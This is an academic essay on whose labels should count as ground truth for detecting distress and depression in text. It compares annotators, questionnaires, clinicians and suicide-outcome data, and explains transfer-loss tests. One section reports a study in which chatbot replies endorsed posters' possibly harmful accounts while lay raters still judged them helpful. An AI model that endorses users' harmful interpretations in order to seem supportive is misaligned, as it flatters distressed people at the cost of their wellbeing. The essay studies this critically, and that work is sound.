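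Severity labels are closer to ratings of how intense a feeling is. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings from both writers and observers for *CAREBench*. People described a recent emotional event and rated their feelings on a seven-point scale, and five observers then rated each of 500 accounts. Observers rated negative feelings as slightly less intense than the writers did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 came closer to the writers' ratings, with normalised errors of 0.24 and 0.25 for negative feelings, against 0.32 for human observers. But a rater who stays near the middle of a scale also avoids large errors, so a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of the writer. GPT-4o had also helped the writers assemble their accounts from answers to guided questions, which may have made the accounts more explicit than spontaneous posts.

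Annotators misread some writers more often than others. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) analyses 1,001 one-sentence descriptions of emotional events, with the emotion word removed. Annotators chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for male writers and 23.6% for female writers. A majority vote of five annotators reduced the error rates to 23.4% and 18.2%, but the gap remained.

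How well observers' labels match people's own reports may also depend on the subject. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' labels against speakers' own reports. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.3 for how pleasant or unpleasant the speaker felt and about 0 for how calm or excited. When the content was personally significant to the speaker, agreement on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. Posts about distress usually matter a lot to their writers, so observers' labels might work better for them than for everyday posts, but the study did not test this.

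An author's label is not a perfect criterion either. Nobody can verify it, and some authors in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* chose "neutral" for posts with clear emotional language. Authors may also express something other than what they feel. In about 10% of the posts that Bagdon and colleagues tested, the main emotion the author felt differed from the one they meant to express, and readers did much worse on these posts. The night-shift worker may have wanted to express tiredness while feeling something much worse, and would then answer "What did your post express?" differently from "How were you?".

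### Questionnaires

A questionnaire replaces that open question with standard ones about particular symptoms. The BDI-II, a widely used depression questionnaire, covers 21 symptoms, including sadness, guilt and loss of energy. For each symptom, the person chooses one of four statements of increasing severity.

The organisers of eRisk, a series of research challenges on detecting risk online, used the BDI-II to get a criterion that did not depend on annotators. Reddit users filled in the questionnaire and gave researchers access to their posting histories. From 2019 to 2021, competing teams built systems to predict each user's answers from their posts.

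However, these answers describe a person rather than a post. Pérez, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues (2025) point out in *DepreSym* that the eRisk data don't link symptoms to particular passages. To label 21,580 sentences, they went back to human readers. Three assessors, one of them a trained psychologist, judged whether each sentence was about a given symptom and revealed something about the writer's own condition.

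If the night-shift worker had a high BDI-II score, A would have been right to suspect depression, but B could still maintain that nothing in the post justified the suspicion. A questionnaire completed close to the time of the post can help establish whether the writer was depressed, but not how much a reader should have inferred from the post alone.

### When the text and the questionnaire disagree

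People can also answer a questionnaire inaccurately. In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined cases where a person's words and PHQ-9 score did not match. At two South Korean hospitals, 3,699 people described one joyful and one painful memory aloud. The researchers trained language models to predict each speaker's PHQ-9 score from the transcript. They counted a score of 5 or more as depression, a low cut-off that includes mild symptoms.

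The best version had an AUC of 0.789. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 cases in which the model's confident prediction contradicted the questionnaire. Both agreed with the prediction in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other 4.

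In 10 of the 12 cases, the PHQ-9 score was below the cut-off but both psychiatrists saw depression. They suggested that some people experienced their distress as physical symptoms or had little awareness of their own mood. One person's resignation, summed up as "Isn't everyone like this?", may have led to a low score.

These cases are weak evidence that the psychiatrists and the model were right. The psychiatrists had helped design the study and saw the model's predictions and explanations before judging them. They also read the same transcripts as the model, so all three could have made the same error.

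The psychiatrists' comments suggest that they were sometimes rating something other than what the PHQ-9 measures, which is symptoms over the past two weeks. In several cases, they cited childhood adversity or other risk factors while noting that the transcript contained little about the person's current mood. One person had spoken about a dead son, and a psychiatrist remarked that distressing words were to be expected. Everyone had been asked for a painful memory, and someone who describes a terrible past may feel reasonably well now. In a fairer test, psychiatrists would interview the people without knowing their questionnaire scores or the model's predictions.

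### Clinicians' ratings and patients' ratings

Even after an interview, clinicians and patients often rate severity differently. According to *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression*, the two ratings often share only about 25% of their variation at the start of a treatment trial, a correlation of 0.5. Trials admit only people who are already unwell, which narrows the range of severity and lowers the correlation. Still, the disagreements are not entirely random. Older people tend to report milder symptoms than observers see, and clinicians commonly find that chronically depressed patients are slow to recognise their improvement.

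In *Self-reported versus clinician-rated symptoms of depression as outcome measures in psychotherapy research* (2010), Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 48 psychotherapy trials in which both patients and clinicians rated depression. The benefit of therapy was larger when clinicians did the rating, by 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30) in Hedges' g, which is the difference between treated and untreated groups in standard deviations.

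Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, repeated the comparison with 91 trials and 7,250 participants. The benefit of therapy was 0.87 by clinicians' ratings and 0.75 by patients' own, a difference of 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21). This is below the 0.24 they treat as clinically relevant.

Clinicians reported larger benefits from therapy than patients did, although many researchers had worried that patients would exaggerate the benefits because they knew whether they had had therapy. Clinicians' expectations may contribute to this gap, which was 0.10 when they did not know who had received therapy and 0.20 when studies did not report that they were unaware. But the estimate of 0.20 is very uncertain (−0.03 to 0.43). Clinicians may also notice improvements that patients miss.

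The gap was zero in trials of adults in general and 0.20 in trials of specific groups, such as older adults or women with depression around childbirth. Part of the gap in the specific groups may come from questionnaires designed for them, because the overall gap fell to 0.05 when Miguel and colleagues left out two of those questionnaires.

These are average differences in improvement, so we can infer little from them about individual patients. If clinicians rated half their patients too high and the other half too low by the same amount, the averages would still match. The correlation of 0.5 should worry a developer more, because it implies that labels could look accurate when compared with clinicians' ratings but much less accurate when compared with patients' own.

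### What happens later

Labels can be tested against later events, which do not depend on how anyone interpreted the text. The best-studied outcome is suicidal behaviour. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, followed 1,818 psychiatric patients from a Boston emergency department. Clinicians estimated each patient's chance of a suicide attempt within one month and within six months. Patients answered questions on a tablet about their symptoms, history and suicidal thoughts. After adjustment for people lost to follow-up, 12.9% made an attempt within one month and 22.0% within six months.

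| Information used for the prediction | AUC at one month | AUC at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and clinician's assessment | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Adding the clinician's assessment to the patient's answers made almost no difference. However, machine learning combined each patient's answers to at least 67 questions into a score, so the result doesn't compare patients' intuitions with clinicians'. Clinicians had also estimated the risk "if untreated", whereas many patients presumably received treatment, and when a clinician recognises a danger and prevents the attempt, the estimate counts as a false alarm.

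Other studies also find that clinicians predict self-harm only moderately well. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues in which clinicians identified 31% of the people who later harmed themselves and correctly ruled out 85% of those who did not. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians flagged patients much more readily, identifying 74% of those who later injured themselves without suicidal intent but ruling out only 52% of those who did not. Formal scales are not clearly better, since *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items* found that their items predicted repeat self-harm no better than clinicians' or patients' own overall estimates.

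Suicide itself is so rare that even a good predictor produces mostly false alarms. To see why, take the odds of the event before a warning and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the warning is among people who go on to have the event than among those who do not:

odds after the warning = odds before it × likelihood ratio

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found average likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. They then calculated what a ratio of 10 would mean in different populations.

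| Outcome within a year | How common it is | Share of flagged people who have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

In the general population, about 999 of every 1,000 people flagged would not die by suicide that year.

Rare events also make it hard to compare annotators. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* tracked 4,000 hospital visits for self-harm. Within six months, 28% of the visits were followed by another episode and 0.5% by suicide. If the writers of the 1,198 Reddit posts rated by in-group and out-group readers had been at the same high risk, about six would have died by suicide, far too few to show which group had judged the posts better. Attempts are more common and would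 give a more useful comparison, but they would still miss people in severe distress who never harm themselves.

### The recipient's judgement

The obvious person to judge a chatbot's reply is the person who receives it. *What Users Cannot See* examines what such judgements might miss. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers measured how far each reply soothed the poster, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the poster's account of what had happened and who was to blame.

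Replies written as a friend endorsed the writer's account more than replies written without a role, while replies written as a therapist endorsed it less, and both were more soothing than the no-role replies. The researchers then showed 94 US adults a post and its three replies. These lay raters found the replies similarly helpful, with average ratings of 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

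The study's two clinically trained annotators looked for the same behaviours as the lay raters. Both annotators found a form of endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of lay raters found it in 18 of these (60%). The researchers conclude that ratings of helpfulness can miss harm, because a reply can feel supportive while reinforcing a harmful interpretation of events.

It is unclear how much worse lay raters are at detecting endorsement than at detecting other things. They detected 67% of the instances of offering another view, and the true figure for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, because there were only 30 instances. The trained annotators' ratings were also a weak standard for endorsement, since their agreement with each other (weighted kappa) was only 0.40. The average lay rating agreed with the average trained rating about equally well (0.41), although averaging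 somewhat favours the lay raters in that comparison.

The lay raters were also judging replies to strangers. Someone who is upset about a partner may value agreement more than an onlooker does, or may notice that a reply has missed the point. Researchers who wanted to use the recipient's judgement as a criterion would have to ask the people who wrote the posts, and preferably ask them again some weeks later, when they could tell whether the reply had helped. The study did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone has been treated unfairly.

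### Which disputes evidence can settle

Whether the night-shift worker is depressed is a question of fact, even if the boundary of the diagnosis is partly a convention. A careful interview and a questionnaire from the same week would be fallible, but they could show that A or B was probably wrong. However, A and B could agree on every fact about the writer and still disagree about whether the post should trigger a crisis message.

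Let p be the probability that the writer needs help, M the harm of missing someone who does, and F the harm of contacting someone who does not. If contact would prevent the harm, a platform should send the message when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose A and B both put p at 30%. If A thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as an unwanted message, A's cut-off is 10%, so A would send the message. If B thinks the two are equally bad, B's cut-off is 50%, so B would not. Follow-up studies could improve the estimate of p and show how often crisis messages help or alienate people, but they could not show how much an unwanted message to one person should count against a missed crisis in another.

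A single clinical standard is therefore more plausible for diagnosis than for intervention. Even for diagnosis, the evidence does not clearly show that clinicians are better readers than laypeople, because neither the transcript review nor the emergency-department study compared the two groups.

Perspectivists have their strongest case in disputes about when to intervene or what counts as a helpful reply, since people who might receive the message have a strong claim to a say in the cut-off. They have a weaker case for treating every reading of a writer's condition as equally legitimate. If annotators with a history of depression were consistently closer to writers' questionnaire scores than other annotators, or consistently further away, that would be a reason to give their labels more or less weight accordingly. We can't predict which from the small advantage of readers who share a writer's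 age, gender and race.

With an external criterion, researchers could also score each annotator separately, which matters if individuals differ more than groups do. Writers could complete the PHQ-9 when they post, and clinicians, people who have had depression and people with neither background could all rate the same posts. If the most accurate annotators came from every group, a developer would do better to select annotators by their past accuracy than by their background. None of the studies described here had all of these elements.

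## What a model learns from one group's labels

Most developers have no external criterion, so they train a model to reproduce whatever labels they have. If clinicians supplied the labels, the model may learn signs of distress that other careful readers would also recognise, or it may learn judgements particular to those clinicians. Researchers could test this directly by training one model on clinicians' severity labels and another on labels from people with lived experience, then scoring both models on both groups' labels. No published study appears to have done this. The available evidence comes from how training works, comparisons of other kinds of labels, and models transferred between datasets.

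### How training passes on a threshold and cues

Suppose a simple model checks a post for withdrawal from other people (x₁) and poor sleep or exhaustion (x₂). Each is 1 if the post mentions it and 0 if not.

log-odds that the post is serious = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Training starts with arbitrary values for b, w₁ and w₂. The program predicts a probability for each labelled post, compares it with the annotator's label, and shifts the three numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the predictions stop improving, without ever checking a label against the writer's actual state.

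The intercept b captures most of the annotator's threshold for flagging a post, and the weights capture the cues the annotator responds to. An annotator who flags few posts lowers b. One who flags withdrawal more readily than exhaustion makes w₁, the weight on withdrawal, larger than w₂, the weight on exhaustion.

Suppose training on A's labels gives b = −2, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and training on B's gives the same weights but b = −4. The night-shift post mentions both things, so its log-odds are 1 in A's model and −1 in B's, or probabilities of 73% and 27%. With a cut-off of 50%, only A's model flags it. But A's model gives every post log-odds 2 higher than B's does, so raising the cut-off on A's model to 88% would make the two models flag the same posts.

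No such adjustment works for C, who responds to unanswered calls, and D, who responds to broken sleep. If C's model gives withdrawal a weight of 2 and poor sleep a weight of 1, and D's model does the reverse, C's model ranks a post that mentions only withdrawal above one that mentions only poor sleep, and D's model ranks it below. Training adjusts a language model's weights by the same principle, but there are millions or billions of them, and nobody can read an annotator's cues from them so easily.

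Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, measured how much a model gains from learning cut-offs alone. Language models marked which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms appeared in Reddit posts from the DepSeverity dataset, and a rule turned the symptom count into one of four severity labels. In one version, Chen set the cut-offs in advance, so that one or two symptoms meant mild, three or four meant moderate, and five or more meant severe. In the other, a program chose the cut-offs that best matched 600 labelled posts from the same dataset. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, these were one symptom for mild, two for moderate and three for severe.

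Fitting three cut-offs raised agreement with the dataset's labels on new posts (weighted kappa) from 0.42 to 0.53, although DeepSeek's symptom marks were identical in both versions. The cut-offs captured a good part of the annotators' standard. On a second dataset, DepSign, fitting them made almost no difference.

### The cross-perspective test

In a cross-perspective test, two groups label the same posts under the same instructions. Researchers train one model on each group's labels, using equal numbers of posts and labels, and score both models on both groups' labels for posts that neither model has seen. Invented F1 scores might look like this:

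| Model trained on labels from | Scored on clinicians' labels | Scored on labels from people with lived experience |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| People with lived experience | 0.62 | 0.60 |

It is tempting to read along the top row and conclude that the clinicians' model loses 0.15 when it meets the other group's labels. But labels from people with lived experience might simply be harder to predict, for example because those annotators agree less with one another. The model trained on their labels reaches only 0.60. The better measure is the *transfer loss*, which compares the two models on the same test labels:

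transfer loss = score of the model trained on group B, on B's labels − score of the model trained on group A, on B's labels

With clinicians as A and people with lived experience as B, the loss is 0.60 − 0.55, or 0.05. With the groups swapped, it is 0.70 − 0.62, or 0.08. Researchers should report both losses. The loss can be negative, because a model trained on one group's consistent labels may predict a second group's labels better than a model trained on the second group's own inconsistent labels.

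A positive loss still might not reflect the group's viewpoint. If three clinicians labelled all the posts, the model may have learned those three people's habits. Researchers can check for this by scoring models on *held-out annotators*, people from the same group who supplied none of the training labels, but most studies lack this control.

Suppose six people in each group label every post, and the researchers train one model per group on three people's labels and hold out the other three's labels for testing. On the held-out labels from annotators with lived experience, the model trained on their group's labels might score 0.52 and the clinicians' model 0.50. The gap would then be 0.02 instead of the original 0.05, so most of the original gap would have come from individual habits. Researchers would need to repeat this with different splits, since any three people may be unusual.

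Another control is to assign annotators to groups at random. If random groups produce as large a transfer loss as clinicians and people with lived experience do, the loss is not evidence that profession or experience matters. Orlikowski and colleagues used this control with toxicity ratings, comparing models given each annotator's real demographic group with models given random groups. Their data did not allow a full cross-perspective test, because annotators from different groups had mostly rated different comments.

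Many mental-health datasets have too few annotators for either control. A model trained on Kim's labels in *Beyond the Flag* could learn Kim's own habits along with any that psychiatrists share. Other psychiatrists rated only 20 of the posts, which is far too few to tell the two apart.

### The 100 posts again

In the earlier example of 100 posts, A flagged 40 and B flagged 20, all of them among A's 40. A model that reproduced A's labels perfectly would flag every post that B flagged, so its recall on B's labels would be 100%. But B flagged only half of the posts the model would flag, so its precision would be 50%.

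Now suppose B still flags 20 posts, but only 10 of them are among A's 40. A and B then agree on 60 posts, the 10 that both flag and the 50 that neither flags. Chance agreement is still 56%, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.09.

| | All of B's 20 are among A's 40 | Only 10 of B's 20 are among A's 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between A and B | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Recall of A's model on B's labels | 100% | 50% |
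| Precision of A's model on B's labels | 50% | 25% |
| Best precision at 100% recall, after moving the cut-off | 100% | 40% |
| Highest possible AUC on B's labels | 1.00 | 0.81 |

In the first case, if A and B rank the posts in the same order, a higher cut-off leaves exactly B's 20. In the second, ten of the posts that B flagged rank below 30 posts that only A flagged. Any cut-off low enough to include those ten also includes the 30, so at best 20 of the 50 flagged posts match B's labels. A higher cut-off misses those ten.

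Moving the cut-off in the first case requires some of B's labels, to show where it should go, and a model that gives graded scores. A model that outputs only A's yes-or-no decisions treats all 40 flagged posts alike, so no new cut-off can separate them. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by reporting AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks posts, or by using a small set of B's labels to adjust the cut-off before measuring the transfer loss. Any remaining loss is more likely to come from cues than from the cut-off.

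Chen tried a similar repair on real labels. When asked directly for a severity label, DeepSeek often rated posts too high. Chen used 600 labelled posts to find the best way to shift its answers, such as changing "severe" to "moderate". Agreement on DepSeverity rose from 0.22 to 0.33. But DeepSeek reached 0.50 without any labels when the prompt told it to reason about symptoms first, so shifting the answers had fixed only part of the problem.

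The choice of score also affects which method looks better. On DepSign, DeepSeek's direct answers agreed poorly with the labels (kappa 0.11) but missed only 9 of the 50 severe posts. Its symptom counts with fitted cut-offs agreed better (0.20) but missed 49. Because only 7% of the posts were severe, a method could improve its kappa while almost never choosing that label. A developer who used kappa alone to adjust a model to another group's labels might therefore produce one that misses nearly all the severe posts.

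### The closest existing tests

El-Tawil and colleagues studied emotion in speech rather than distress in posts. They trained models on observers' labels and scored them against speakers' own reports. One of their test sets, MuSE, has 273 short monologues labelled by both observers and the speakers themselves. A language model trained on observers' ratings of podcasts predicted how pleasant or unpleasant each speaker felt. Agreement was 0.64 with the observers' labels and 0.31 with the speakers' own, where 1 is perfect agreement.

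MuSE's own observers agreed with the speakers little better than the model, which was trained on other observers' labels. When El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the MuSE observers' ratings over each monologue, the averages agreed with the speakers' reports at 0.35. This fits the idea that a model's ratings differ from the writer's because its annotators' ratings do. But the observers rated short segments and the speakers rated whole monologues, which would also lower agreement.

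The drop from 0.64 to 0.31 can't be attributed to transfer, because no model was trained on the MuSE speakers' own reports for comparison. Self-reports may be hard to predict from words whatever labels a model is trained on. The researchers gave their models extra training on self-reports from acted conversations in another collection. On the MuSE speakers' reports, one language model then improved slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34, while another fell from 0.31 to 0.27 and an audio model fell from 0.26 to 0.04. Acted speech differs from natural speech, so these changes are weak evidence about the value of self-reports as labels.

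*Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* compared depression models trained on different labels, using the health records of 644,387 US adults rather than text. One model learned from clinicians' diagnoses, another from patients' PHQ-9 scores, and a third from cases where the two matched. The models were about equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.64, but they relied on different information. Gender, race and marital status strongly influenced the model trained on clinicians' diagnoses but not the other two. Only anxiety mattered consistently in all three.

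This is the best evidence that the source of a depression label can change which cues a model uses. But the patient-reported label required a PHQ-9 score of 26 or 27 out of 27, while clinicians' diagnoses would include much milder depression, so the models may have differed because they were predicting different degrees of illness. The published summary gives no scores for a model tested on the labels used to train another.

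Two other projects come close. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Understanding Annotator Perception*, built models from annotations by the writers themselves and by third parties, and found that the third parties often misjudged the writers' psychological states. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) describes models trained to write peer-support replies grounded in lived experience, with benefits that varied by context and model. Because the task was to write replies, a model could learn to sound like a peer without learning how peers judge severity.

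Researchers could already run a version of the cross-perspective test on the Reddit posts that Aquilina and colleagues collected. Each forum had roughly 27 in-group raters, enough to hold some out. With only 200 posts per forum, the models would have to be simple or start from an existing language model. The test would also measure the effect of knowing which forum a post came from, since only in-group raters knew this. The out-group's pooled labels were too high about as often as too low, so a single change of cut-off would probably not remove any transfer loss.

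### Evidence from other tasks

*From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI in psychology, states that models trained on labels from particular perspectives fail to learn general patterns. Its only source for this claim is Geva and colleagues (2019), who studied tests of language understanding. They found that models did better when they were given the identity of the crowdworker who produced each example, and often did worse on examples from crowdworkers who had not contributed to the training data.

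Geva and colleagues' study was an early use of held-out annotators, but its crowdworkers had written the test questions themselves. A model could recognise a person's favourite phrases and typical answers. Annotators of distress do not write the posts, so a model can learn their habits only from the labels they choose. The survey's claim may be right about mental-health labels, but these results don't establish it.

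Goyal and colleagues (2022) came closer to the cross-perspective design in a study of toxic comments. They asked African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters from neither group to label the same comments, then trained separate models on each group's labels. Raters' identity affected how toxic they found comments about African American or LGBTQ people. But the raters were judging remarks that might target people like themselves, which differs from judging how a stranger feels.

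### Expert and crowd labels for suicide risk

Shing and colleagues introduced the Maryland data on suicide risk in 2018. *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media*, a 2022 evaluation by a different team, covers 866 people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch. Experts labelled 245 of them, and crowdworkers labelled the other 621. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 among the experts and 0.55 among the crowdworkers.

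Expertise is only one possible reason for that gap. The crowdworkers had a list of risk factors to follow and the experts did not. The two groups also read different people's posts. The researchers combined the experts' ratings using a statistical estimate, and the crowdworkers' ratings using a vote weighted by each worker's past reliability.

For each set of labels, the 2022 team compared the language of people labelled at risk with that of people labelled at no risk. In both sets, the at-risk group used more negation and more words such as "I" and "me", and wrote with less social confidence. Experts and crowdworkers therefore seem to have responded to some of the same things, or to things that go along with them.

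However, this analysis could not show how the groups' cues differed. The researchers kept only features that were significant and pointed the same way in both sets of labels, reasoning that a feature significant in only one set might reflect chance or the crowdworkers' lower reliability. This was a sensible way to find dependable signs of risk, but it would have excluded any feature that only experts or only crowdworkers responded to.

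When the team trained models to distinguish people at risk from people at no risk, they pooled both sets of labels to get enough data. The models had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.68. About 72% of the labelled people had crowdworkers' labels, so the models learned mainly from those. The team did not report training a model on one group's labels and testing it on the other's.

They cite an earlier finding by the Maryland researchers that crowdworkers tended to overestimate the risk of lower-risk people. Errors in one direction suggest that crowdworkers apply a lower threshold than experts, and a developer could correct for much of that by raising the cut-off. But even if a model trained on the crowd's labels did badly on the experts' labels, the cause could be differences in the instructions or the people being rated, or more noise in the crowd's labels. To isolate the effect of expertise, both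 groups would have to rate the same people's posts under the same instructions.

### Labels that a new reader could not reproduce

Chen's September 2026 study also tested whether a new reader could reproduce a dataset's labels. Chen, who is not a clinician but has worked with clinicians for more than five years, rated 100 posts from DepSeverity and 102 from DepSign without seeing their labels or any model's answers. The rating guide drew on the severity bands of the BDI-II and the nine symptoms in the DSM-5.

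On DepSign, Chen's ratings agreed with the gold labels at 0.416, slightly above two leading language models on the same posts (0.395 and 0.368). On DepSeverity, Chen reached 0.199 and the best model reached 0.485, a difference of 0.285 (95% interval 0.106 to 0.450). Of 25 posts labelled severe, Chen thought 13 contained nothing depressive.

One explanation is that models pick up patterns in how the original annotators worked, though none of these models was fine-tuned on DepSeverity for the study. The prompts for a severity label included no labelled examples, and only the symptom-counting method used the 600 labels, to set its cut-offs. Chen does not name the method behind the 0.485, but DeepSeek reached 0.50 on the full test set without using any of the labels, so a score of that size does not require fitting. The dataset might have been in a model's original training data, or the model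 might respond to the same features of a post as the annotators did.

Chen also considers noise in the gold labels, and two posts with identical text were labelled "minimum" and "severe". But random noise should lower everyone's agreement with the labels, and the model was scored against the same labels as Chen, so noise alone cannot easily explain why the model did so much better.

The remaining possibility is that Chen and the original annotators were rating different things. Chen's ranking of the posts also matched the labels less well on DepSeverity (a correlation of 0.25) than on DepSign (0.44), so a stricter threshold does not fully explain the result. Chen and the annotators seem to have relied on different cues, but this difference cannot be traced to anyone's background, because the original annotation guide is unavailable and a single reader may have unusual habits.

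Chen found that every DepSeverity post also appears in Dreaddit, a dataset about stress, and that none came from a forum for depression. Of the 56 posts labelled severe in the test set, 34 came from forums about anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and only 3 mentioned self-harm. The original annotators may therefore have labelled severe suffering of any kind as severe depression.

Chen then trained a simple classifier to predict DepSeverity's labels without using the text of the posts. Its only inputs were each post's forum, its stress label in Dreaddit, and its numbers of votes and comments. It scored 0.333, higher than any language model that Chen asked directly for a severity label (0.219 to 0.299). A model trained on these labels could score fairly well by learning where people post, a cue the annotators may never have used.

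### Other reasons a model transfers badly

Researchers who report that mental-health models transfer badly have usually changed the texts, and often how people were selected, rather than the annotators. Their results show how much performance can drop even when the annotators' viewpoint plays no part.

Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, isolated the effect of time. They returned to Twitter users who had disclosed a depression diagnosis several years earlier, along with a comparison group, and collected their newer tweets, keeping everyone's original label. They then trained a simple classifier on each of three periods and tested each on all three. On tweets from 2012 to 2015, the classifier trained on the same period had an AUC of 0.71, and the one trained on tweets from 2018 to 2021 had an AUC of 0.65.

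That is a transfer loss of 0.06, even though the annotator stayed the same. There was no loss in the other direction, since the older classifier scored 0.69 on the newest tweets and the newer one scored 0.68. One reason may be that the labels fitted people best around the time they disclosed their diagnosis.

Harrigian and Dredze also found accidental differences between the two groups. The depression group included many fan accounts for celebrities such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the comparison group had unusually many daily horoscopes. A classifier can use these differences to score well on this dataset and then fail on another that lacks them.

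How well a depression model performs can also depend on where people live and what they write about. *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models* (2024) reports that, in a seven-country test, models trained on standard datasets did worse on Twitter users in the Global South than on those in the Global North. An analysis co-written by Dredze (2021) linked errors in depression models to topics specific to a period or demographic group.

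Differences in setting or writing style can look like a difference in viewpoint. If a model trained on clinicians' labels for hospital patients did badly on Reddit posts rated by people with lived experience, the cause might be the raters, the setting or the way people write in each place. A cross-perspective test avoids this problem by having both groups rate the same posts.

### Whether symptom-based labels transfer better

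A defender of a single clinical standard might blame poor transfer on vague severity labels. They might argue that a model trained on labels tied to symptoms or questionnaires would transfer better because it would have less room to learn any rater's habits.

*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest support. The paper compares an ordinary classifier built on BERT, an older language model, with versions that had to base their decisions on the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. The table covers models trained on the TRT dataset, in which the depressed users came from the forum r/depression and the comparison users from r/AskReddit, a general forum. In the other two datasets, eRisk and RSDD, depressed Reddit users were identified from statements about a diagnosis.

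| Model trained on TRT | Tested on TRT: AUC, F1 | Tested on eRisk: AUC, F1 | Tested on RSDD: AUC, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unrestricted | 0.98, 0.82 | 0.84, 0.15 | 0.66, 0.22 |
| Scores for nine symptoms only | 0.92, 0.64 | 0.85, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.35 |
| Nine symptoms plus one free score | 0.95, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.59, 0.21 |

The unrestricted model did best on TRT, perhaps because it could recognise the topics of r/depression, but it was much less accurate on other datasets. The symptom model was somewhat less accurate on TRT but transferred better. Adding just one score that the symptom model could use for any purpose lowered its AUC on RSDD from 0.78 to 0.59.

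Both kinds of transfer problem seem to appear here. On eRisk, the unrestricted model and the symptom model ranked users about equally well overall, but their F1 scores differed widely, which suggests that a badly placed cut-off caused much of the unrestricted model's poor performance. On RSDD, the unrestricted model also ranked users worse than the symptom model did, so a new cut-off would not have been enough.

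Nguyen and colleagues changed the model but kept the same labels. Those labels came from diagnosis statements or forum membership, and the symptom detectors learned from phrases the researchers had listed, such as "can't sleep". The results support restricting what a model can use, but they do not show that annotators' symptom labels transfer better than their severity labels.

Chen's results are less favourable to the symptom approach. When the cut-offs were fixed in advance, the two leading models did not do significantly better by counting symptoms than by reasoning about the post and choosing a label. A smaller model did benefit on DepSign, mainly because it had been calling most posts severe, but with symptom counts it missed 47 of the 50 severe ones. The two studies may be compatible. BERT had learned from thousands of labelled users and could pick up a dataset's accidental cues, so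 restricting it to symptoms helped. Chen's models had no training labels to learn such cues from, so restricting them would help less.

Labels from questionnaires have had only limited testing. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, had language models play invented people, fill in questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 and explain each answer. They trained programs to predict the scores from the explanations, then tested the programs on transcripts of 63 people with clinical depression and 52 without. The programs classified up to 68% of these people correctly. Calling everyone depressed would have been right for 55%, so something the programs learned from artificial text carried over to real speech. The study had no comparison model trained on observers' labels, so it is unclear whether the questionnaires helped.

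Symptom labels also depend on who reads the post. When a clinical psychology intern working with Milintsevich and colleagues reread posts for loss of interest or pleasure, agreement with the existing labels was barely above chance. Asking raters about individual symptoms instead of overall severity may only move the disagreement to a different question. A proper test would have clinicians and people who have had depression label both the symptoms and the severity of the same posts. Researchers could then compare, for each kind of label, how much worse a model performs when it is trained on one group's labels and tested on the other's.

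## Whether one model can represent several viewpoints

If a model learns different things from two groups' labels, a developer could train a separate model for each group, but each would have fewer labels to learn from. Researchers have also built single models that learn from everyone's labels while keeping different people's judgements separate. They have tested these models mainly on hate speech, toxic comments and emotions, so the results may not carry over to distress.

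### What the designs produce

Suppose A and B rate the night-shift post along with two new raters, E and F. A and E have had depression and choose "moderate". B and F have not had it and choose "mild". A dataset with one gold label per post needs a tie-break, and a model trained on such labels gives one answer without showing that people would disagree.

A model can instead have one output per annotator. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built such a model on BERT in *Dealing with Disagreements*. All annotators share the part that turns a text into numbers, and each has a separate final layer that predicts that person's label from those numbers. In the earlier two-cue model, annotators would share the detectors for withdrawal and exhaustion, but each would have their own b, w₁ and w₂. The design can therefore capture differences in annotators' thresholds and in how much weight they give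 each cue.

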